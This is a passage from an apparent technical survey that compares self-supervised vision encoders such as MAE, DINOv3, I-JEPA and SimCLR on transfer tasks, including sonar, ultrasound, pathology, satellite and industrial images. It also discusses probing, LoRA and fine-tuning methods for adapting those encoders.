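| PCL-v1 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 29.8 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 55.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 78.0 | 50.7 | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised | 77.2 | 73.8 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 25.6 |

SimCLR-v2 and SeLa-v2 had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SimCLR-v2 was the best of all 14 encoders at predicting surface direction and SeLa-v2 was the worst. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well on classification with many labels, less well on detection and surface direction, and not at all on skin lesions. PCL-v1 was the worst at classification and the best at segmentation, but its segmentation rank means little because eight of the 14 encoders scored within half a point of each other.

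Ericsson and colleagues could not control how long the original teams trained each model or which augmentations they used. All 13 methods were contrastive or based on clustering, so the benchmark includes no masked-image methods like MAE. Its rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper's warning about ImageNet accuracy has held up well.

### Reading a table of transfer scores

Scores can be compared only within one table. Siméoni and colleagues reported a depth error of 0.309 for DINOv3 on NYUv2 with a linear layer, while Yang and colleagues reported 0.559. Siméoni's team tested a model eight times as large, and the two teams also used different test protocols.

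Error bars usually cover fewer sources of variation than they seem to. The MAE baseline of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues scored 60.28 ± 0.07 on ImageNet, but the ±0.07 comes from retraining the linear head three times on a single pretrained encoder. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with another pretraining run or a slightly better recipe. They changed the recipe by starting with a four-layer encoder and repeatedly copying its last four layers until it had 24. This took about 20% less computation and raised the score to 63.64. Copying middle layers instead gave 59.59. For DINOv3, the same kind of change moved the score by only 0.3 points. A 3-point gap between MAE and another method could therefore come from tuning.

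Different metrics can rank the same models differently. On Sintel, Pixio had a much higher relative error than DINOv3, but slightly more of its pixels fell within the standard depth metric's tolerance (75.8% against 75.6%). A few very large errors would produce this pattern, and whether they matter depends on the application.

Averages across tasks can be misleading. Goldblum and colleagues convert each score $x$ to $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the models on that task, and then combine the results. Applying this to the ImageNet and camera-rotation columns of Englert and Dubbelman's results gives DINOv2 z-scores of 1.72 and −1.41, for an average of 0.15. Image MAE gets 0.39 and 0.60, for an average of 0.49. Image MAE therefore ranks first overall although it leads on neither task, so another model would be better for anyone interested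 in only one of them. The average also depends on which models are in the table, since they determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

The effect of the objective also depends on whether the encoder stays frozen. In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised pretraining with several contrastive objectives on 12 datasets, including satellite, medical and sketch images. With a linear probe on the frozen encoder, the best objective, which combined supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses, beat ordinary supervised pretraining by an average of 5.63 points. After fine-tuning the whole network, the lead was 0.43 points (88.56% against 88.13%), or 1.48 points with only 1,000 labelled images for fine-tuning. For someone fine-tuning with plenty of labels, the objective probably matters less than frozen-encoder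 results suggest.

### Which tasks to include in a test

The target task itself is the best test if there are enough labels for it. Otherwise, public datasets can stand in for it, provided that they depend on the same kind of information:

| The target depends on | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The category of the whole image | Linear probe or nearest neighbours on a dataset absent from the pretraining data |
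| The outlines of regions | Segmentation |
| Distance or the shape of surfaces | Depth and surface direction, each with a linear and a stronger head |
| Movement of the camera or of objects | Camera pose and point tracking |
| Printed text | Questions about documents and charts |
| Exact colour | Sorting objects of one kind by colour |

Colour is easy to overlook because few benchmarks test it separately. When Ericsson and colleagues reconstructed images from encoder features, the supervised network preserved colour better than the self-supervised ones. They suspect that the colour distortion in the self-supervised augmentations is the cause.

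One dataset per row may not be enough, since seven different models came first across the nine segmentation tasks in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026). Tasks may also need to be divided more finely than by type of output. *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that reconstruction-trained satellite models ranked near the top at estimating low-level quantities such as cloud cover and biomass, but low at identifying crops and land cover.

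A comparison should test a few layers of each candidate, because results from the last layer alone can understate what an encoder contains. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) reports that DINOv2's information about surface direction and depth peaked before its final layers.

A network trained from scratch on the target labels is also a useful baseline. In the 3D medical benchmark, such a network came second at predicting a patient's age from a brain scan, ahead of all seven encoders of the same architecture pretrained on the full unlabelled collection.

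## Choosing for data unlike ordinary photographs

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and videos of everyday scenes. An ultrasound frame, a sonar strip or an X-ray of a metal casting has no natural colour, often has no central object, and contains noise that cameras don't produce. Findings from photographs only partly apply to such data.

The choice depends first on whether unlabelled images of the same kind are available, because without them the only options are released models. If they are available, the next question is which alterations leave an image's meaning unchanged, since joint-embedding objectives rely on them. The choice then depends on whether the useful signal is fine texture or the layout of large structures.

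### Released models on factory images

In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) compared two released versions of ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other was trained to imitate the large DINOv3 model on web images. They attached a standard segmentation or detection network to each and trained it on the target data, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned. The first two rows of the table are mIoU scores and the last two are average precision.

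| Target data | Training images | ImageNet labels, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 5,332 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 158 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aerial photographs | 4,474 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of castings | 706 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

With fine-tuning, DINOv3 led by 1 to 2.3 points on the three colour datasets and trailed by 1.9 on the X-rays. Every score comes from a single run, and the rubber-ring scores use only 39 validation images, so these leads are weak evidence. The frozen X-ray result is stronger evidence because, even with a whole detection network trained on top, the DINOv3 encoder scored little more than a third as high as the other encoder.

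Gharbage and colleagues suggest that X-rays differ too much from web images in texture and appearance for DINOv3's features to be useful. The experiment can't show whether the objective explains the result, because the two encoders also learned from different images and one was a convolutional network trained to imitate a transformer. Architecture mattered at least as much as pretraining here. An older ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 24.4 on the X-rays after fine-tuning. An encoder trained on ImageNet labels, even an older one, is worth considering for X-rays when no unlabelled collection is available.

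### Pretraining on images of the same kind

Early evidence favoured pretraining on unlabelled target images when they were available. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) used SimCLR to pretrain a separate ResNet-50 on one million images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, iNat21 (10,000 species of plants and animals), Places365 (scenes) and GLC20 (remote sensing). They then trained linear probes for each model on all four datasets. The GLC20 column gives mean average precision and the others give accuracy, all in per cent.

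| Pretraining | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places365 | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| GLC20 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |
| Supervised, on the target | 79.1 | 74.1 | 53.9 | 82.6 |

Pretraining on the target's own domain gave the highest accuracy on every target dataset, by 12 points on iNat21 and by 1.5 on Places365. Mixing domains didn't help. An encoder pretrained on 250,000 images from each of the four datasets scored 41.0% on iNat21, below the 45.1% from the 250,000 iNat21 images alone. Cole and colleagues suspect that varied images are easier to tell apart, which makes the contrastive task so easy that the encoder learns little from it. Adding images from the same domain did help, but by less as the dataset grew. Going from 50,000 to 250,000 images often added more than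 10 points, while going from 500,000 to a million typically added only 1 or 2.

These results cover only one contrastive method, one architecture and classification. They also compare equal numbers of images, whereas in practice the alternative to a million satellite images is usually a released model trained on a billion web photographs. Against such a model, the advantage of pretraining on satellite data mostly disappears. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) pretrained iBOT on MillionAID, a remote-sensing collection about as large as ImageNet, and found no consistent benefit over general-purpose pretraining. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that a second version of DINOv3, which the DINOv3 team trained on satellite imagery, did not match the ordinary one on GEO-Bench, a set of satellite tasks. The ordinary version also beat specialised satellite models there, although it used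 only the three colour channels and they used every band available.

Specialised models can also be fragile. In *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026), satellite-specific encoders did well within their own domain but much worse across scenes, while encoders pretrained on natural images stayed stable. Some of the advantage reported earlier for satellite-specific models may have come from weak baselines. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) cites work by Corley and colleagues showing that ImageNet models become a strong baseline once the satellite images are resized and normalised as in pretraining. Testing this baseline takes very little work and should come before any new pretraining.

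Colour satellite images are probably an easy case for web models, since they show roads, fields and buildings. Galaxies look less like anything in a typical web photograph, and *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that small encoders pretrained directly on Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images, clearly beat the web models DINOv2 and DINOv3, both with a linear probe and after full fine-tuning. The paper was testing its own method, so an outside replication would be valuable.

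### When the collection is small

Masked objectives seem to work better with small pretraining sets, or at least they did in 2021, when El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues compared DINO with BEiT in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* BEiT hides image patches and predicts which of 8,192 visual "words" each one matches. The matching word is a coarse version of the patch's pixels. They shrank the pretraining set but kept the number of updates the same, then fine-tuned each encoder to identify species in iNaturalist 2019 and measured accuracy in per cent.

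| Pretraining images | DINO | BEiT | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet (1.3 million) | 78.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 73.1 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| 1% of ImageNet | 70.1 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| COCO (118,000) | 71.9 | 74.4 | – |

DINO was best with all of ImageNet and worst with 1% of it, while BEiT hardly changed. Most of DINO's 6.5-point loss on COCO is associated with the collection's small size, not with its photographs, which show cluttered scenes instead of one main object. Clutter could hurt DINO because two crops of the same scene may show different things, but COCO is about as small as a tenth of ImageNet, and DINO scored only 1.2 points lower on COCO than on that tenth.

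The same pattern appeared in object detection on COCO. A base-size transformer pretrained with BEiT on COCO alone reached an average precision of 46.7, compared with 46.3 when pretrained with BEiT on ImageNet and 45.5 when pretrained on ImageNet with labels. Pretraining with DINO on COCO gave 43.1, about the same as training from scratch on a longer schedule (43.0). On a set of 8,144 car photographs, a small transformer scored 92.7% when pretrained with BEiT on those photographs, 92.4% when pretrained with BEiT on ImageNet, and 35.3% when trained from scratch.

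Clip art, paintings and sketches are the images in the study least like photographs, and pretraining on ImageNet's labels did best on them. On sketches, a small transformer pretrained that way reached 72.5%. It reached 70.7% after pretraining on the sketches themselves with SplitMask, a variant of BEiT by El-Nouby and colleagues that adds a contrastive loss, and 68.5% after pretraining on ImageNet with BEiT. All these scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they are less relevant to anyone who plans to keep the encoder frozen.

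Later joint-embedding methods cope better with little data. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mine-JEPA*, pretrained on just 1,170 images from side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed with sound. They cut the images into about 153,000 overlapping patches and trained a small transformer with the loss from the LeJEPA paper:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{NV}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\lVert z_{i,v}-\bar z_i\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{sig}}$$

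Here $z_{i,v}$ is the projector's output for view $v$ of patch $i$, and $\bar z_i$ is the average over that patch's $V$ views. The first term makes the outputs for different views agree. The second, called SIGReg, prevents collapse by penalizing the outputs' distance from a standard normal distribution. The method hides no patches and has no predictor, so it is a joint-embedding objective despite its name.

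The task was to classify sonar patches as mine-like objects, other objects or empty seabed. Models were scored by F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms, averaged over the three classes. Mine-JEPA, which started from ImageNet weights and added 256,000 synthetic sonar patches, reached 0.820, and a fine-tuned DINOv3 of the same size reached 0.810. Their accuracies (83.8% and 83.4%) differ by less than one patch on a test set of only 110. Mine-JEPA's pretraining patches also came from all 1,170 images, including the test images, though without their labels. The two models tied, which is notable because DINOv3 was pretrained on more than a billion images.

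Continuing to pretrain DINOv3 on the sonar patches lowered its F1 from 0.810 to 0.706, and to 0.677 with the synthetic patches. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that strong pretrained features are easy to damage. However, they ran those tests with $\lambda = 0.02$, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 improved F1 from 0.756 to 0.799 for the encoder with ImageNet weights, so better tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

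### When nobody knows the right augmentations

The sonar experiments also give the clearest measure of how much the wrong augmentations can hurt. Sonar images use false colour to show the strength of an echo, so shifting the hue doesn't correspond to anything on the seabed. Kwon and colleagues pretrained two encoders from random weights on the same real patches. One used the usual augmentations for photographs, including changes of hue and saturation, conversion to grey, and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. The other varied only brightness and contrast, and added vertical flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees to match the way sonar scans. F1 was 0.725 with the sonar set, 0.557 with no pretraining, and 0.312 with the photographic set, which is about as good as guessing.

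The choice among joint-embedding losses made much less difference. With real patches, the sonar augmentations and ImageNet weights, F1 was 0.806 for SimCLR, 0.799 for SIGReg and 0.774 for both VICReg and BYOL. When the synthetic patches, which are grey while the real ones are coloured, were added, BYOL fell to 0.693 while the other three scored 0.80 or above. Someone working with a new kind of image should therefore ask a person who knows the instrument which changes are harmless before comparing losses.

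It isn't obvious which alterations of a DNA sequence or a table of particle measurements are harmless. Masking avoids this question because it needs only an input that divides into pieces. *DABS 2.0* (Tamkin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested three such objectives on 12 kinds of data with the same small transformer. MAE restores the hidden pieces. Capri uses a contrastive loss to pick out each hidden piece's vector from those of the other pieces in the same input. ShED shuffles some of the pieces and trains the network to detect which ones moved. Each method ran with 15%, 50% and 85% of the pieces hidden or shuffled, followed by linear probes. The table gives each method's best result across the three settings for seven kinds of data, where higher is better.

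| Data | No pretraining | ShED | Capri | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | 22.4 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 39.0 |
| Proteins | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.5 | 32.2 |
| Satellite images, 13 bands | 62.3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 86.3 |
| Semiconductor wafers | 77.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 93.9 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 85.2 | diverged | 85.3 |
| Particle physics | 54.8 | 68.0 | diverged | 70.0 |
| Speech | 24.9 | 42.1 | 28.9 | 29.4 |

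Pretraining nearly always helped, but no objective was best everywhere. MAE was far ahead on satellite images and DNA, and ShED on speech. Tamkin and colleagues found no pattern that would predict the best method or how much of the input to hide. Each setting was run only once, and taking the best of three slightly inflates every method's score. Their MAE also lacked the deeper decoder and fed mask tokens through the encoder, both of which hurt MAE on photographs, so the full MAE design might score higher than the table shows on continuous data such as speech and sensor readings.

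The DNA test includes a shift in time. Pretraining used a million sequences from 10 bacterial classes discovered before 2011, and the probes covered those classes plus 60 others discovered between 2011 and 2016. Because the newer bacteria have their own labels, the test measures whether an encoder trained on old bacteria is useful for new ones, not whether an old classifier still works. MAE's score of 39.0 is well above the 22.4 without pretraining, but it averages the old and new classes, so it doesn't show how much worse MAE does on the new ones. The score also depended heavily on the share of the input hidden, falling to 26.6 with 15% hidden and 25.7 with 85%. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) pretrained on the task's own DNA sequences instead of a large separate collection, and the resulting models matched or beat models trained from scratch across several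 tasks.

### Local texture or a large structure

When in-domain images are plentiful and reasonable augmentations are available, the choice of objective may depend on the kind of signal. In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) pretrained small vision transformers with MAE, DINOv3 and I-JEPA on two kinds of medical image, 4.7 million ultrasound frames and about 5 million patches from 9,498 microscope slides covering 28 types of cancer. They kept DINOv3's masked loss term but left out the term it adds to protect patch features in long runs.

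All encoders stayed frozen. For ultrasound, the classifier was a linear probe. A pathology slide is too large for one pass through the encoder, so a small attention network combined the patch representations into one prediction per slide or patient. The table gives some of the results as AUROC in per cent (50 is chance).

| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound: fatty liver | 65.9 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
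| Ultrasound: thyroid tumour | 69.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Ultrasound: ovarian tumour | 78.4 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
| Ultrasound: gallbladder lesion | 66.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Slides: lung cancer type (CPTAC) | 77.1 | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Slides: ovarian cancer type | 73.5 | 92.0 | 55.2 |
| Slides: prostate cancer grade | 81.9 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

On the slides, DINOv3 performed best on all five tasks. On ultrasound, it performed best on five of eight, by at most 2.3 points, and I-JEPA performed best on the other three. Ivezić and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 suits local signals, such as the shape of cell nuclei, and that I-JEPA suits signals spread over a large structure, such as signs of fatty liver disease.

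Their analysis of the features partly supports this. They measured how similar each patch of an ultrasound frame was to a point inside the liver. I-JEPA's similarity maps followed the liver's outline significantly better than DINOv3's did, and DINOv3's attention went to high-contrast edges such as the diaphragm. On the slides, two pathologists who reviewed the attention maps blind found that individual parts of DINOv3's attention consistently picked out particular structures, such as nuclei. They described I-JEPA's maps as diffuse.

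The evidence for this rule for choosing an objective, though, comes mostly from one task. I-JEPA leads by a wide margin only on fatty liver. Its next-largest lead is on thyroid nodules, which don't fit the rule because they are small and local.

I-JEPA's results on slides are also so close to chance that the training itself may be at fault. The team used mostly default settings and stopped training when the loss levelled off. I-JEPA got 3 passes over the ultrasound data and 11 over the slides, while MAE got 20 over each. In latent prediction, the loss is a poor guide to when to stop because the targets change during training too. The settings also list a warm-up of 40 for I-JEPA, and if that means epochs, its learning rate was still rising when training stopped. DINOv3, by contrast, got a separate peak learning rate for slides. Adding SIGReg to I-JEPA didn't improve its pathology results,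 which makes collapse a less likely cause but is little evidence about the schedule.

MAE came last on all eight ultrasound tasks, as the noise-strength rule would predict for images full of speckle. It beat I-JEPA on four of the five slide tasks, and Ivezić and colleagues suggest this may be because restoring pixels preserves fine texture. DINOv3's lead over MAE on slides is more reliable than its lead over I-JEPA, and it agrees with Camelyon17, where joint-embedding encoders beat plain autoencoders by a wide margin with the usual head. *SatDINO* (2025) reports a similar advantage for DINO over MAE-based models on satellite images, where the same object can appear at very different scales. DINO already trains an encoder to handle this by matching small crops to large ones.

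DINOv3's success with nuclei would have been surprising a few years earlier, because fine detail was a known weakness of contrastive learning. Cole and colleagues found that SimCLR was about as good as supervised training at telling broad groups apart in iNat21, such as plants from animals, but 30 points worse at telling species apart. BYOL, a newer method, was still about 25 points behind supervised training on species. They doubted that colour distortion was the whole reason, since a smaller gap of the same kind appeared on ImageNet, for which the augmentations were designed. They hypothesised that subtle features seldom help to match two views of an image, so a contrastive loss does little to preserve them. DINOv3's masked term may explain its success on slides, but no experiment here tests this by removing the term.

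Image resolution matters for the same reason. When Cole and colleagues halved the resolution of SimCLR's pretraining images, its accuracy on sharp ImageNet photographs fell by about 15 points. At a quarter of the resolution, it fell by about 34 points. A supervised network lost far less. Heavy JPEG compression and speckled pixels harmed SimCLR much less than reduced resolution did. Anyone who shrinks large scans or slides to save computation should test the effect of shrinking them before blaming the objective for poor results.

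Magnification can change which kind of signal matters. Ivezić and colleagues used slides at 20× and expect that a different objective might work better at 10×, where the arrangement of glands stands out more than single cells. So it makes sense to ask a pathologist or an inspector what they would look for in the exact crop the encoder receives, not in the full image on their screen.

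## Choosing how to adapt the pretrained model

After shortlisting a few encoders, an engineer has to decide how much of each to change. The options range from training a small classifier on frozen features to updating every parameter. This decision also affects which encoder is best, because a masked model that performs poorly under a linear probe can be one of the strongest after fine-tuning.

### Four tests of the same encoders

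The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of four base-size vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The figures are from *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
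| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |

The linear-probe scores span 27 points, while the fine-tuned scores span only 1.2. DINO ranks second under linear probing and last after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned scores come from the methods' original papers, which used different training recipes, so the order within the last column is not a reliable ranking. But the recipes are unlikely to explain why SimMIM trails DINO by 26 points under linear probing and not at all after fine-tuning.

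An attentive probe closes much of the gap without changing the encoder, and on a new dataset it can reverse the ranking. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, a base-size MAE scored 43.3% on iNat21 species classification with a linear probe and 70.7% with an attentive one, while DINO scored 63.7% and 70.1%. At the next larger size, MAE trailed iBOT by 14.7 points with the linear probe and led by 2.0 with the attentive one. MAE's features evidently contain much of the detail that distinguishes species, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

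Fine-tuning also narrows differences unrelated to masking. *STRADAViT* (2026) adapts vision transformers to radio-telescope images. Choosing training crops around the radio sources raised the F1 score by up to 9.3 points under a linear probe, but by only 1.6 to 2.6 points after fine-tuning.

### Between a linear probe and full fine-tuning

The usual attentive probe multiplies every patch token by a learned matrix and then compares the result with a learned query. Since training sets both, a single learned vector $u_j$ per head can replace them. This is the design that *Attention, Please!* proposes:

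$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = V_j\,a_j$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the patch tokens, $a_j$ holds the weight that head $j$ puts on each patch, and $V_j$ is a learned linear transformation of the tokens. The classifier receives the concatenated $y_j$. For tokens of length 768, 32 learned vectors of that length need about 25,000 parameters, compared with about 590,000 for the usual design. The two designs are mathematically equivalent, and with 12 heads on MAE both scored 75.1%.

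LoRA (low-rank adaptation) goes a step further by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices to the pretrained weight matrices, which stay fixed. On MAE, the best of more than 40 LoRA variants reached 76.7% with 1.95 million trainable parameters, and the best attentive probe reached 75.6% with 1.38 million. Combining LoRA with an attentive probe gave 77.0% with 0.85 million. Full fine-tuning trains 87 million parameters and reaches 83.6%, so methods that train far fewer parameters still perform much worse on a masked model when labels are plentiful.

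### Where the class information ends up

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, looked inside base-size transformers pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers regard the same images as similar. Let $X$ hold one layer's representations of $m$ images, one per row, and let $Y$ hold another layer's. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain the similarity of every pair of images, and

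$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The simplest form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) subtracts the average representation from every row, multiplies the two similarity matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

Suppose one encoder maps two dogs and a car to the numbers 1, 1 and −2, and another maps them to 1, −2 and 1. The first groups the two dogs together while the second groups one dog with the car, so their CKA is 0.25. If the second encoder instead gave −5, −5 and 10, the CKA would be 1, because rescaling or flipping the whole space doesn't change the grouping. Both similarity matrices are $m \times m$ regardless of vector length, so CKA can also compare a transformer with a convolutional network.

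DINO and MoCo v3 were very similar except in the last three of their 12 blocks. MAE differed from both, mostly in its attention and normalisation layers. Two joint-embedding models with different architectures were more alike than a joint-embedding transformer and a masked one, so Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the objective shapes the representation more than the architecture does. Giving a new network only a pretrained model's attention patterns doesn't always transfer the model's abilities. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this helped for seven model families, but for four others, including DINOv2, it hurt unless the new network also had the original's architectural components.

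Shekhar and colleagues then trained linear probes on the class token from the last layer, from the last layer plus the best earlier layer, and from all layers together. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Last layer | Last and best earlier layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

Probing the class tokens from every layer raised MAE's score by 2.4 points and lowered the other two models' scores by about half a point. On the last layer alone, using a three-layer probe instead of a one-layer probe raised MAE's score by 1.3 points. Both gains are small next to the 7.9 points that an attentive probe adds to the same linear score, so most of the information a linear probe misses in MAE is probably in the patch tokens rather than the earlier class tokens.

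Fine-tuning moves this information. After fine-tuning MAE on ImageNet's labels, Shekhar and colleagues found that the earlier layers no longer added anything to a probe on the last one. The fine-tuned MAE had also become highly similar to the pretrained MoCo v3. They then trained a generative model to generate images from each representation. Images generated from pretrained MAE features always faced the same way as the original, while those from DINO and MoCo v3 features faced either way, as did those from MAE features after fine-tuning. Ignoring left-right orientation is useful for naming an object, but it would harm a task such as telling which way an arrow points.

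The trend partly reverses on tasks that depend on location. Shekhar and colleagues trained an object detector on each encoder and measured average precision on COCO.

| Encoder | Frozen | Frozen, small objects | Frozen, large objects | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 | 51.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 | 48.8 |
| DINO without small crops | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 | not reported |
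| DINO | 32.6 | 19.9 | 44.1 | 47.7 |

In detection with a frozen encoder, MAE beat MoCo v3 overall and on small objects. It beat DINO only when DINO was retrained without its small crops, and then by 0.3 points. The ordinary DINO, the version people download, was better than MAE at every object size. MAE's advantage in detection is much clearer after fine-tuning. Using earlier layers also improved detection for all the encoders, so even with a joint-embedding model it helps to read more than the last layer when the task depends on location.

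### Which layer to cut at

The classification gains from earlier layers are related to the older practice of discarding the projector. Bordes and colleagues tested their explanation that discarding it helps because the pretraining task differs from the downstream task. They trained SimCLR with positive pairs made of different images from the same ImageNet class, so that the contrastive task matched classification. The projector's output then gave better ImageNet accuracy than the encoder's. When they instead paired each image with its nearest neighbour according to an earlier self-supervised model, which needs no labels, the encoder's advantage over the projector shrank on several tasks.

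Rendered scenes show the same pattern on a smaller scale. A network trained to predict how an object was rotated gave the best rotation estimates from its last layer, but the lamp's position was easiest to read three to five layers earlier.

For an ordinary SimCLR encoder, Bordes and colleagues found that the encoder's output was best for ImageNet, while the projector's first layer was best for satellite images, rendered scenes and ImageNet with 1% of the labels. On corrupted photographs, a supervised network with a three-layer head had the highest error, 63.3, when the entire head was discarded and the encoder's output was used. The error was 58.0 at the head's first layer and 59.0 at its last.

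Many releases include only the encoder, but if the projector is available, its first layer takes almost no effort to test. For masked models, earlier encoder layers are more promising, unless the decoder is as deep as Pixio's.

### Reshaping MAE's last layers without labels

Fine-tuning reorganises MAE's upper layers using labels. Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Tuning*, do something similar without them, in three steps. They pretrain MAE as usual, then freeze the encoder and train a small contrastive head on top for 20 passes over the data. Finally they train the head and the upper half of the encoder together for 20 to 80 passes, with smaller learning rates for lower layers and the bottom half still frozen. The loss is

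$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(n(z_i)\cdot z_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(n(z_i)\cdot z_j^+/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ come from two views of image $i$, and $n(z_i)$ is a random choice among the stored vectors nearest to $z_i$. Using a neighbour instead of $z_i$ itself makes the network match different but similar images, which reduces its dependence on hand-made augmentations. All this adds at most 10% to the cost of MAE pretraining.

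The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for large vision transformers. Lehner and colleagues trained a classifier on the frozen encoder when using up to five labels per class, and fine-tuned the encoder when using 1% or 10% of the labels.

| Labels per class | MAE | iBOT | MAE after contrastive tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 34.9 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
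| About 13 (1%) | 67.7 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| About 130 (10%) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Plain MAE is nearly useless with one label per class and catches up with iBOT at about 130 labels per class. Contrastive tuning removes most of this weakness, though it works less well in smaller models. With a base-size transformer, the tuned MAE reached 76.9% under a linear probe, compared with 79.5% for iBOT. All these tests used ImageNet, the pretraining data, so they don't show whether tuning helps on a new domain. It may even hurt there, since tuning trains the upper layers to group ImageNet's objects.

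### Fine-tuning on shifted data

Fine-tuning usually outperforms a linear probe when the test data resemble the labelled training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe when the test data differ from the training data, even if the pretrained features are perfect.

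For example, suppose the correct answer is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, so multiplying the feature by 2 gives $y$. In the labelled data, $x_2$ is always 0. A linear probe learns the multiplier 2 and predicts correctly on all inputs. Fine-tuning with the multiplier starting at 0 changes the multiplier and the feature together. Because $x_2$ is 0 in the labelled data, the gradient can change only the feature's coefficient on $x_1$. Training ends with the feature $1.60x_1 + x_2$ and the multiplier 1.25, so the model predicts $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This fits the labelled data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't 0.

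If the multiplier instead starts at 2, the value from the linear probe, the training error is already zero and nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning everything from there (LP-FT). For linear encoders with $k$ outputs, they prove that the error of ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

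at every moment of training. Here $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, $\epsilon$ bounds the error of the pretrained features, $w_\star$ is the correct overall linear function, $\theta$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted inputs' second-moment matrix. With a perfect initial head, $\varphi$ is zero and the bound gives no penalty. It also gives none when $\epsilon$ is large, so the argument applies only to good features.

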